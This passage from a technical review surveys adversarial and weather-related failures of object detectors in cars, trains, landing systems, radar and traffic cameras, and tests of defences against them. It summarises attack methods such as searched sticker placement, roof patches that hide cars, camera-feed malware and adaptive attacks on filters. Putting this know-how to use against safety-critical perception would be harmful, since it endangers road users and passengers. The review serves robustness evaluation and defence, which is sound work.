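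The table gives the share of accidents that each safeguard prevented. The simulated driver notices danger immediately and reacts 2.5 seconds later. The last column also includes openpilot's limits on acceleration and braking commands.

| Error in the model's output | Driver alone | Emergency braking on the same false data | Emergency braking on independent data | Driver and independent braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
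| Distance to the car ahead | 40% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| Steering | 48% | 40% | 41% | 53% |
| Both | 69% | 26% | 42% | 52% |

Emergency braking systems decide when to brake using the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Suppose a car at 60 km/h is 5 metres behind another and closing at 3 metres per second. The time to collision is 1.7 seconds, and Chen and colleagues' system brakes with full force. If false data add 38 metres to the gap, the calculated time rises to 14 seconds and the system does not brake. An independent sensor prevents this error, but a second safeguard that uses the same camera output largely repeats it.

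Adding safeguards did not always help. When the attack affected both distance and steering, the driver alone prevented 69 percent of accidents, but the driver and independent emergency braking together prevented 52 percent. The braking system had priority over the driver and blocked steering corrections that would have kept the car in its lane.

Independent braking was less effective in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023). Their attacker installs malware that alters the camera feed when acceleration is most dangerous. All 1,000 simulated runs ended in a collision without emergency braking, 89.6 percent did when the braking system shared the altered feed, and 48.7 percent did when it had its own camera. This attacker is far more powerful than someone with a printed pattern, so the figures are weak evidence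 about stickers. They do show that the 100 percent in Chen and colleagues' study depends on the attack and the braking rules, and doesn't hold for independent sensors in general.

The driver is the least realistic part of both simulations. Chen and colleagues varied the reaction time and found that a driver who reacted within one second prevented 78 percent of the steering accidents, compared with 40 percent at 3.5 seconds. Real drivers who trust the system may not be watching at all. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test platform that connects CARLA to real cars and records drivers' eye movements, brain activity and takeovers. These measurements could replace the fixed reaction times, but the paper does not report any attack results.

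## Failures without an attacker

Fog, darkness, dirt and stray stickers also change what a car's camera records, although nobody chooses them to cause an error. The conclusions an experiment with such changes can support depend on whether researchers pick them at random, pick ones typical of real roads, or search many candidates for the most harmful. Suppose a sticker makes a network misread a sign in 1 percent of the positions where it could land. A sticker that lands at random then has a 1 percent chance of causing an accidental error, while an attacker who tries 100 random positions has a 63 percent chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of finding one that works.

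### Fog, snow, blur and noise added to photographs

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, built the standard test of this kind. They took the ordinary test photographs of three collections and applied 15 corruptions to them, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, simulated snow, frost and fog, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. Developers may not train on them, because the test is meant to measure how a detector copes with changes it has not seen before. If $P_{c,s}$ is the detector's score under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its mean performance under corruption and the share of its normal score that it keeps are

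$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

These results concern accidental failures rather than attacks, because nobody chose the corruptions to fool the detector. The average does not reflect typical driving, since it gives all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity equal weight, as if a car met severe pixel noise as often as light fog.

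Faster R-CNN kept 60 percent of its score on PASCAL VOC and 50 percent on COCO. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with many small objects, it kept only 33 percent, falling from 36.4 to 12.2 mAP.

The average conceals large differences between corruptions. *GIFT* (2026) reports separate scores for Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes, using a more lenient overlap requirement under which the detector normally scores 42.2. It scored 29.8 in simulated fog and 32.0 with altered brightness, but only 2.2 in simulated snow and 0.5 with Gaussian noise. The size of the change to the pixels poorly predicts the damage. Michaelis and colleagues point out that fog shifts the whole image but leaves local structure intact, while impulse noise does great harm by changing only a few pixels.

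Random noise as faint as a typical adversarial perturbation does little harm, but the benchmark's noise is plainly visible.

### Detectors since 2019

Newer detectors do better in bad conditions, mostly because they do better in general. The table compares scores before and after image corruption. The COCO and Cityscapes scores use different overlap requirements, so only the last column is roughly comparable between the two datasets.

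| Detector | Photographs | Clean | Corrupted | Share kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% | Michaelis and colleagues |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | COCO | 50.6 | 32.7 | 65% | Michaelis and colleagues |
| YOLOv5s | COCO | 39.8 | 19.9 | 50% | *Suppress and Diversify* |
| YOLOv8s | COCO | 46.1 | 25.5 | 55% | *Suppress and Diversify* |
| Faster R-CNN | Cityscapes | 42.2 | 15.4 | 36% | *GIFT* |
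| Faster R-CNN on frozen DINOv2 | Cityscapes | 44.0 | 29.3 | 67% | *GIFT* |
| GIFT | Cityscapes | 62.7 | 43.5 | 69% | *GIFT* |

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) retested Faster R-CNN on COCO, where it scored 37.6 on clean images and 17.5 on corrupted ones. YOLOv8s scored 8.5 points higher on clean images and 8.0 points higher on corrupted ones, so corruption lowered both models' scores by almost the same amount. Hybrid Task Cascade, a much heavier model from 2019, still beats YOLOv8s on corrupted images. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found that YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and the transformer RT-DETR all decline similarly as corruption gets worse.

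DINOv2 is a large transformer, unrelated to the DINO detector, that learned general image features from a huge collection of pictures. In the Cityscapes rows, using it as a fixed feature extractor raised Faster R-CNN's clean score by less than two points but nearly doubled its score under corruption. Broad pretraining evidently helps with unfamiliar conditions, a benefit that clean accuracy does not reveal. The approach is slow, however, and a version of GIFT processed about five images per second on a desktop graphics card.

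An easier remedy aims to reduce the detector's reliance on texture. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on the original Cityscapes images plus copies with textures taken from paintings. This raised its score on corrupted images from 12.2 to 17.2 and left its score on clean images almost unchanged.

### Real weather and real darkness

Simulated snow may be harder or easier for a detector than real snow. Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors only on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos, and tested them on real photographs of bad conditions from another collection, ACDC (*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, 2026). YOLO11m, the best of the five, scored 68.2 mAP in clear weather, 68.8 in fog, 51.7 in rain, 51.6 in snow and 31.7 at night. Faster R-CNN also lost about half its score at night.

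The score overstates the loss at night because it gives cars, people, buses and trucks equal weight, though the night photographs contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, compared with 2,000 cars and 829 people. YOLO11m's score fell by 78 percent for buses and 91 percent for trucks, but by 22 percent for cars and 35 percent for people. Some of the loss may also come from the different streets and cameras in the ACDC collection. The study can't separate their effect from that of darkness because it has no clear-weather ACDC images for comparison.

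Michaelis and colleagues avoided that problem by using only BDD100K. A Faster R-CNN trained on daytime images lost 28 percent of its score at night. One trained on clear-weather images lost 15 percent in snow and less than 1 percent in rain, although many of the "rainy" images show little more than a wet road.

YOLO11m missed many people in single images without any attack. At the confidence threshold that Mahin and colleagues used, it found 36 percent of the labelled people at night and 55 percent in clear daylight. Many of the people it missed were probably distant or partly hidden, and a car gets many more frames in which to find them.

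Detection in the dark is harder at high speed, because camera motion blurs the little contrast that remains. In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026), YOLOv8 averaged 34.2 mAP over a range of real conditions but only 12.9 at high speed without lighting. Two transformer-based models also dropped in that condition, Co-DETR from an average of 53.2 to 25.6 and SAM3 from 56.1 to 26.8. The paper attributes YOLOv8's lower scores to its reliance on local image regions, but differences in model size and pretraining could explain them equally well.

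Traffic-light detectors show the same weakness. *TigAug* (2025) applied twelve synthetic changes of weather, camera and light to traffic-light images. YOLOX, the detector family that Autoware uses for this task, lost 32 percent of its score on average, and Faster R-CNN lost 54 percent.

### Stickers, leaves and cracked glass

The clearest comparison of random changes with changes found by search is *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* (Bayzidi, Smajic et al., 2022), by a group at Volkswagen and the Technical University of Munich. The group trained eleven classifiers on German traffic signs and covered the signs with ordinary-looking stickers, adjusted to each photograph's brightness, contrast and blur. In the random version, they placed up to five stickers at random and repeated this 100 times. Accuracy barely changed, even when the stickers covered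 up to 20 percent of the sign.

In the searched version, the program tried every sticker in 100 random positions, kept the one that most increased the network's error, then repeated the process for the next sticker. Only the positions of these ordinary stickers had changed, but two or three were now enough to bring accuracy on the 30 km/h and "children crossing" signs close to zero.

The group then put the stickers found by the search on real signs and filmed them from a car, starting 50 metres away. They tested only two or three networks per sign. The table gives the share of frames that the networks classified correctly.

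| Sign | No stickers | Ordinary stickers, searched positions | Stickers by Eykholt and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 98% | 1% | 29% |
| Yield | 100% | 3% | 67% |
| No entry | 100% | 5% | 72% |
| Children crossing | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Stop | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary stickers caused more errors than patterns computed to fool a network, while covering slightly less of the sign. The search mostly placed them over the part of each sign that distinguishes it from others, such as the 3 that separates a limit of 30 from one of 20 or 80. This also explains why positions chosen to fool one network, ResNet18, worked well against others, cutting average accuracy across all eleven networks to 30 percent. But a driver may also be unable to read a 30 whose first digit is covered, so some of these signs are damaged rather than adversarial.

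Bayzidi and colleagues conclude that stickers put up by ordinary people would not usually fool the networks. Their evidence supports this for stickers placed at random, but vandals may not place them that way. If vandals tend to put stickers in the middle of a sign, the typical risk is higher than random placement would suggest. Measuring that risk would require photographs of real vandalised signs.

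Etim and Szefer (2024) used leaves in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* because a leaf on a sign looks accidental. They digitally placed a maple, oak or poplar leaf on pictures of five signs and searched over a grid of positions, eight angles and sizes from 10 to 50 percent of the sign's area. The classifier misread the sign in 10 of the 15 combinations of leaf and sign. With each of the three leaves, it misread a "merge" sign as a pedestrian crossing with about 97 percent confidence. No leaf made it misread the yield sign, and only the maple leaf made it misread the stop sign.

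The study counts each combination as a success if even one placement worked and does not report how many placements failed, so its results cannot be used to estimate how often a falling leaf would cause an error. The target model, LISA-CNN, is also easily fooled.

Damage to a camera affects every image it takes. In *Generating camera failures as a class of physics-based adversarial examples*, Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari (2024) simulated how a crack spreads through glass from a random point of impact and laid the result over street photographs. By the usual definition these are random failures, not adversarial examples as the title has it, because nobody searched for cracks that would cause errors. With crack patterns taken from real photographs, YOLOv8's average precision fell from 59.0 to 50.7 for cars and from 12.4 to 3.6 for trucks, but rose from 25.6 to 69.7 for pedestrians. The rise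 is more likely to come from a change in which pedestrians were scored than from better detection, because the test scored only objects behind the cracks, and these differed from one pattern to the next.

The same group's *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras* (2026) adds two real-world experiments in which broken glass made detectors fail. Dirt and water can have similar effects. Michaelis and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated raindrops on a windscreen lowered a detector's accuracy.

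### Whether robustness to weather carries over to attacks

If one kind of robustness brought the other with it, a manufacturer could test in fog and snow and learn something about stickers. There is a mathematical reason to expect a connection, which *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) develops. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near a photograph and lies at a distance $d$ from it. Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every colour value crosses the boundary with probability

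$$p = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If noise causes an error 1 percent of the time, $d$ is about $2.3\sigma$. In an image with 519,168 colour values, a typical noise pattern has a length of about $720\sigma$. The nearest error is thus about 310 times closer than the noise that occasionally causes one, and an attacker who knows the direction can reach it with a tiny change.

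The same formula shows that the connection has little practical value. Cutting the error rate in noise from one in a hundred to one in a million moves the boundary only from $2.3\sigma$ to $4.8\sigma$, so a detector could become ten thousand times more reliable in noise while an attacker needed a change only about twice as large.

Experiments, mostly on classifiers, give mixed results on whether robustness to adversarial inputs brings robustness to common corruptions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that training on adversarial inputs improved resistance to many corruptions but made networks considerably worse in fog and low contrast. A plausible reason is that such training makes a network less sensitive to faint, fine-grained changes, whereas fog changes an image broadly and smoothly. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness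 Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reported no agreement in the literature.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that adversarial training can increase a network's reliance on spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the object. For example, a faint perturbation can't erase the pole under a roadside stop sign, so a network trained to rely less on fragile details may rely more on the pole and miss a stop sign mounted on a wall. In response, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) argues that adversarial perturbations can also improve robustness to changed conditions in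 some circumstances.

The largest comparison of detectors, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), tested 61 of them on COCO. Detectors that were more accurate on clean images also tended to do better under corruption, but performance under corruption did not correlate with performance under attack. The benchmark uses each detector's worst result over all corruptions, and almost every detector failed badly on realistic motion blur and fog, so nearly all the corruption scores were close to zero. The paper acknowledges that this would make a correlation hard to see even if it existed. The benchmark also used general-purpose attacks, which can make a detector look more robust than it is.

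The evidence shows that passing a weather test does not imply resistance to attack. It does not establish whether robustness to weather and resistance to attack are independent in detectors. The relationship is even less certain for patch attacks, because most of these studies used faint perturbations.

### Crashes, recalls and investigations

Official records show that perception failures contribute to crashes, but they rarely identify the error inside the network. An exception is the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, which had access to data from the Uber test car that hit her. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, then repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the tracking history it needed to predict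 her path. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, and no one had altered the scene.

Newer cases are less well explained. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla's system depends on cameras, which work poorly in these conditions. The investigation covers whether the software can detect and respond to reduced visibility, but the opening document does not establish what the network detected.

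In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation of the same software, covering about 2.9 million cars. The agency cites six crashes in which a Tesla drove into a junction against a red light. Some drivers complained that the car had failed to detect the signal or display it correctly, which would be a perception error. A car that recognises a red light and drives on anyway has a different fault, and a crash report alone may not show which of the two occurred.

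In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 driverless cars because the cars could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. They carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, but the extra sensors had not removed the problem. The recall notice describes the faulty behaviour and the remedy, but outsiders cannot tell from it how much of the fault lay in detection and how much in planning.

Investigators do not appear to have publicly traced any crash to a deliberate adversarial pattern. Researchers staged all the attacks on production cars described earlier. The lack of a known case is evidence that none has occurred only to the extent that anyone would have noticed one. For such a crash to become publicly known, investigators would have to recover the pattern or a clear recording of it, run the car's own detector on it, compare the result with the detector's output on an unaltered scene, and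 publish the finding.

If investigators examine one crash in five closely, half of those examinations include a test of the detector, and half of the results become public, then each crash caused by a pattern has a 5 percent chance of becoming known. With ten such crashes, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 60 percent ($0.95^{10}$). With a hundred, it would be less than 1 percent. These shares are guesses, but they suggest that the lack of known cases is decent evidence against frequent attacks and weak evidence against a handful. It is even weaker evidence that detectors would withstand an attack, because perhaps nobody has tried one.

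## Studies in rail, aviation, shipping and roadside cameras

Attacks sharply reduce the accuracy of detectors for railway tracks, runways and ships on stored images, much as they do for detectors used in cars. Tests on physical objects are rarer than they are for cars, and most involve traffic cameras, which anyone can approach in their own car.

### Railways and trams

Many driverless trains have no obstacle detector to attack. According to *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026), driverless trains have run since the 1970s, mainly on metros, where restricted access and platform doors let the system assume that the track is clear. The system cannot assume this on open lines, so a driverless train there would need to detect obstacles itself, most likely with cameras.

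In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) at the train manufacturer Alstom write that the rail industry currently uses AI only where safety does not depend on it. They contrast the 80 to 99 percent accuracy that developers typically aim for in AI models with the strictest railway requirement, which allows about one failure in 100,000 years.

Trams increasingly carry object detectors, according to *Two Improved Methods of Generating Adversarial Examples against Faster R-CNNs for Tram* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took up to 220 seconds to compute each white-box perturbation against a tram's Faster R-CNN. A tram at 30 km/h covers 1.8 kilometres in that time, so an attacker could not compute a new perturbation for each view.

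Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Example Generation Method for Vehicle Environment Perception System*, attacked the YOLOv3 detector on 1,094 images from a tram line in Shenzhen. In their example of a hiding attack, changes of up to 5 percent of the colour range made the detector miss the objects in the scene. Another attack made it label cars as buses, which is a less serious error because a tram has to stop for either. Both attacks require editing the image inside the tram's computer.

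Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025) attacked the detection of the track itself. In *Robustness Evaluation of Rail Track Detection Models Under Natural and Adversarial Disturbances*, they combined simulated rain, snow and fog with two black-box attacks. The detector's mAP fell by 87 percent with one attack and 54 percent with the other. These figures include the effects of both the weather and the attacks.

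In *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition*, a study for Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, Otte, Yang and Oswan (2024) found that weather alone can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. They tested a U-Net, a convolutional network that labels every pixel, on 8,500 images taken from the front of trains, from the same collection as its training data. They limited each setting of each effect, such as the density of rain, to a strength that on its own reduced the overlap between the predicted and true track by about 1 percent on average. A program then searched for the most harmful combination of six effects for each type of scene. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.65 at night and in tunnels, 0.42 on city streets and 0.10 for rails on gravel.

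Like the sticker positions, these worst cases were found by search, so they do not measure how often bad weather would hide a track. Some of the chosen effects, such as zooming and padding the image, are not weather effects. The 1 percent limit was an average over all images, and a setting that is harmless in daylight may be severe in a tunnel.

For track faults, Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Rail Detection via Frequency Domain Denoising and Model*, note a lack of tests of attacks and defences on real images of defects. Nobody appears to have published an attack on railway signal recognition. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues illustrate the danger with a picture of an attack on "signaling classification", but the picture comes from a general survey of adversarial robustness. The closest work is *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), which uses patches to attack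 detectors of road traffic lights. It notes that the same patch has to work in every state of the light, which would also be a difficulty with railway signals.

*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) covers signs for locomotives that are shunting (moving around a yard). It adds a monitor that checks every sign the network detects. The monitor could catch a false or mislabelled sign but not one hidden from the network, because there would be no detection to check. The project relies on other measures for missed signs, including systematic testing.

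### Runways

Camera-based landing systems have already flown, and *LARD 2.0* (2026) cites systems that cover much of the approach and landing and have been validated in realistic flight or simulator campaigns. *LARD* (2023), which introduced the first version of this data set, names Airbus and Daedalean among the developers of runway detection with forward-facing cameras, and notes that their networks and training data are not public. Academic attacks therefore use research models and the LARD images, most of which are synthetic views along a landing approach.

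*LipSSD* (2026) reports digital attacks on the one-stage detector SSD. SSD scored 95.1 mAP on unaltered images. On 1,000 randomly chosen test images, it scored 16.0 under a hiding attack, 4.3 under an appearing attack and 1.6 under an attack on the position of the bounding box.

A misplaced runway box may be more dangerous than a missing one. If the system finds no runway, the crew can abandon the landing and try again, but a plausible box in the wrong place may raise no alarm. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) examines a design in which a YOLO detector's box determines which part of the image the next step uses, so an error in the box would also affect that step.

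*Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (Li, Angelov and colleagues, 2024) reports a much smaller loss of accuracy for a defended transformer. The model estimated six quantities, including the distance to the runway and the aircraft's pitch. Under seven digital attacks, its average error rose from 19.5 to 21.4 percent on synthetic images and from 26.3 to 29.0 percent on 103 images from real landings. Switching from synthetic to real images raised the error more than the attacks did. The result is weak evidence of robustness to new attacks, because the group used the same attack algorithms in training and testing.

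The real landing images are the closest that either study came to a physical test. Neither placed a pattern on or near a runway.

### Ships in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed image from the echoes that a moving satellite or aircraft receives along its path, even at night or through cloud. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) attacked YOLOv5 on 100 such images of ships. Their patch darkens the ship in a calculated pattern. The detector's mAP fell from 97.9 to 37.2, and the share of ships it missed rose from 4 to 41 percent. False alarms rose from about one per 23 images to one per image.

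Darkening a ship removes some of the signal that makes it visible. The researchers did not compare the pattern with random darkening of the same strength, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the pattern itself. The comparison with older patches also favours the new patch, because the researchers used the ships' known locations to position it but placed the older patches at random.

The attack altered only stored images, though Zhang and colleagues envisage carrying it out with a jamming transmitter. Since a transmitter can only add a signal, it would have to cancel part of the ship's echo, which requires close synchronisation with the radar and is far harder than printing a sticker. The experiment is also weak evidence about the ordinary cameras that a crewless ship might use. For those cameras, researchers have studied how attacks transfer between YOLO models trained on different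 collections of ship images.

### Traffic seen from above

The best physical evidence on detectors outside cars comes from *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which tested a fixed camera overlooking a side street. The researchers computed a patch against a YOLOv3 model already trained to detect cars from above, then printed it and stuck it on a car's roof. They also tested the patch on a version of the detector that had been trained further on 780 images from that camera and had not been used to compute the patch.

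The table gives the detector's average confidence that a car is present. The usual threshold for reporting a car is 0.5. The moving cars were palm-sized models because driving real cars fast in a small area would have been unsafe.

| Test | Detector | No patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, printed patch | Original | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Side street, printed patch | Further trained | 0.96 | 0.38 |
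| Moving model cars, printed patch | Original | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Moving model cars, printed patch | Further trained | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Drone over a car park, digital patch | Original | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Drone over a car park, digital patch | Further trained | 0.94 | 0.55 |

In the drone images, a random patch lowered the original detector's confidence only to 0.66, so most of the drop caused by the adversarial patch came from its pattern. Further training on local images reduced the problem but did not solve it. On the side street, the further-trained detector's confidence varied so much that it must still have found the car in some cases. The patch transferred poorly to YOLOv11n, a much smaller detector, whose confidence after local training fell only from 0.66 to 0.55.

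Wang and colleagues measured detection, not vehicle counts. If the detector misses one car in 500, the count falls by 0.2 percent, which hardly matters for traffic statistics. The miss matters much more when a system is searching for that particular car.

*Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense* describes patches that made YOLOv8 miss aircraft or detect aircraft that weren't there in MAR20, a collection of images of aircraft seen from above.

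### Licence-plate cameras and the patterned car

In August 2026 the security specialist Bill Swearingen gave a public demonstration at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. TechSpot reported that he and the media company Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock. Flock's cameras read licence plates and identify vehicles by features such as make and colour. According to Swearingen, the camera recorded the Yaris, but the software did not classify it as a car.

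This was one public test, reported by the maker of the pattern, who was raising money to sell patterned clothing. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell It Was* also called it a single test and noted that Donut Media had not yet released its video. Neither outlet mentions a comparison run with the same car uncovered, or explains how Swearingen knew what the camera's closed software had detected. His claim is plausible, given how well the roof patches worked on YOLOv3, but a single test cannot establish a success rate, and any miss could have had another cause.

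Swearingen also said that his patterns defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried. The tests on production cars showed that success against open models does not reliably predict success against a commercial product.

Reading a plate is a separate task from detecting a car, so the demonstration is not evidence that plate reading failed. Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which researchers deceived a plate recognition system by altering real plates, without access to the model's internals.

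### What changes with the setting

Distance makes attacks on fast trains and landing aircraft harder. A train at 160 km/h that brakes at 0.8 m/s² needs about 1,235 metres to stop. At that distance, a person half a metre wide would be only four pixels wide through a telephoto lens with a focal length of 10,000 pixels, which is too few to show a printed pattern. Detecting the person would also be hard without an attack. A tram at 30 km/h that brakes at 1.2 m/s² needs only 29 metres, about the distance at which many of the road-sign tests began, so distance does not protect it in this way.

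A runway is large, but on a typical approach the aircraft's camera views it at an angle of only about 3 degrees to the ground. At 3 kilometres, one pixel of a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels covers about 3 metres of the runway's width and 57 metres of its length, so any pattern meant to work from that distance would have to be very large.

Fixed traffic cameras make the attacker's task easier because a car passing under one appears at nearly the same size and angle every time. The attacker therefore has fewer views to prepare for than with a drone that changes height. This helps because patches work best at the sizes they were optimised for. The printed stop-sign patch that Wu and colleagues tested was much less effective within 4 metres, where it succeeded in only 46 percent of frames, because its optimisation had included few close-ups. *The Vanishing-Truth Patch* (Li, Zhang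 and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in patches used against aerial detectors.

Fences and platform doors make it hard to place a pattern on a runway or metro track. They offer much less protection on open railway lines, because these have level crossings and long unguarded stretches, and none against drivers who put a pattern on their own car.

Other sensors help if the system can use them to override the camera. Train protection systems can enforce speed limits and signals without image recognition, and aircraft have radar and satellite navigation. None of these would reveal an unexpected obstacle on the track or runway, so a camera may be the only way to detect one. A street camera often has no second sensor.

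Whether a person can correct a detector's error in time depends on the setting. An aircraft at 70 metres per second takes 43 seconds to cover the last 3 kilometres, long enough for a pilot to notice a fault and abandon the landing. A train driver can also see the track, but may be unable to stop within the visible distance. Satellite images and traffic recordings don't require a response within seconds, and a person who examines them later may find the ship or car that the detector missed. If someone does check them, an attack has to fool that person as well as the detector.

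The lack of attacks on railway signals and on runway detectors in flight does not show that these systems are harder to fool. Few such systems are in service for researchers to test, and the developers of landing systems keep their networks private. Outsiders therefore cannot mount a direct white-box attack on these private networks, but patterns made for other networks can still work, as two did on the production car C2.

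## Tests of defences

Most published defences work against the attacks their designers tried, but many fail against attacks designed to defeat them. A test is therefore weak evidence that a defence works unless the attacker knew about the defence.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Suppose a filter blanks out every part of an image that has strong, fine-grained texture. Most adversarial patches have such texture, so the filter removes them and the detector finds the object again. An attacker who knows about the filter can add a second term to the calculation that produces the patch $P$:

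$$\min_{P}\; L_{\text{hide}}(P) + \lambda\, L_{\text{filter}}(P)$$

The first term is large when the detector still finds the object, and the second is large when the filter reacts to the patch. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. This adaptive attack produces a smoother patch that may hide the object almost as well and pass through the filter.

Some defences make the gradient harder to calculate. A filter that gives only a yes or no has no useful gradient, so the attacker has to replace it with a smooth approximation. If the defence contains random steps, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as in expectation over transformation. Both workarounds can fail, so an adaptive attack may be unsuccessful because it was poorly designed rather than because the defence is strong.

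RobustDet is a modified version of the one-stage detector SSD in which one component judges whether an image is adversarial and the network adjusts its filters accordingly. Its designers reported a score of 41.5 under perturbations of up to 8/255. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, attacked the released model within the same limit and changed only the size of each step, from 8/255 to 2/255. The score fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended SSD, because the component had only recognised attacks that used large steps. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still cites RobustDet's original scores as better than those of adversarial training.

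### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes the detector to attacks while it learns. For a detector $D$ with weights $\theta$, the goal is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; L_{\text{class}}\big(D_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) + L_{\text{box}}\big(D_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the detector's labels and boxes as wrong as possible. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. A classifier needs only the loss for labels, but a detector also needs one for boxes, so the designer must choose which errors the training attack targets. The detector may learn to resist those errors better than others.

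Detectors usually start from a backbone already trained to classify a large collection of photographs. Li and colleagues found that this pretraining greatly affects how well the detector withstands attacks. The table gives mAP for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, with 20-step attacks limited to 8/255.

| Training | No attack | Attack on labels | Attack on box positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
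| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Adversarial, adversarially trained backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

The best version loses about 11 points on ordinary images, and attacks that target labels still remove more than half of its remaining score. It does not slow the detector down in use. Robust backbones are publicly available, and reusing gradients keeps the compute needed for the remaining training close to normal.

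Defences often protect against only a narrow range of attacks. Wu and colleagues trained a YOLO detector on stop signs with adversarial patches, which cut the success rate of three strong stop-sign attacks from 70–85 percent of frames to 15–19 percent. Patches on cars still succeeded in 50–61 percent, and the success rate of one patch on people rose from 59 to 65 percent. Training on faint perturbations doesn't necessarily help against solid objects either. In *SABER* (2025), a driving detector trained on perturbations of up to 8/255 still lost much of its accuracy when faced with a three-dimensional adversarial object, although the training was light, with attacks on a tenth of the images for two passes through the data.

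ARMOR, the defence that Wang and colleagues developed for the overhead cameras described earlier, trains the detector with patches of random pixels instead of optimised ones. It puts these patches on the cars and, during part of the training, blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes. The method suits sites with few labelled images. Under an attack designed for the defended model, the average confidence that a car was present was 0.62, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the other defences tested. On unattacked images, average confidence was 0.92, slightly below the 0.96 achieved by ordinary further training.

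Most of the gain came from removing the background, which raised confidence under attack from 0.25 to 0.59. This also produced many false alarms until the group added a final round of training that included complete images. With printed patches on real car roofs, ARMOR's average confidence was 0.75, about twice that of the detector with ordinary further training. On moving model cars, its average confidence was 0.59 with a patch but only 0.65 without one, so ARMOR performed poorly under motion blur even without an attack.

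The group then found a stronger adaptive attack than its first by starting the optimisation from random pixels instead of an existing patch. This lowered confidence from 0.62 to 0.48, just under the usual detection threshold of 0.5.

*LipSSD* limits the network's sensitivity directly. If layer $i$ can magnify a change by at most $l_i$, the whole network $g$ satisfies

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \Big(\prod_i l_i\Big)\,\|\delta\|_2$$

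For AlexNet, the product of these limits was almost 800,000. *LipSSD* rebuilds SSD so that nearly every layer has a limit of 1, except one pooling layer and the part that predicts box positions. On KITTI's street scenes, it scored 75.9 under a hiding attack, compared with 32.7 for ordinary SSD, and only 3 points below ordinary SSD without an attack. But the attack was very weak. Its total length was 1, which, spread evenly over 3.1 million colour values, changes each by about a seventh of one brightness step. On PASCAL VOC, with smaller images and a stronger attack, LipSSD scored 37.4 compared with 2.2 for ordinary SSD, but without an attack it scored 56.6 compared with 78.7.

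The two approaches can be combined. A less strictly limited version of *LipSSD* with adversarial training scored up to 15 points higher than adversarially trained SSD on attacks that were not used to train either model, and slightly lower on attacks used to train both.

### Finding and removing patches

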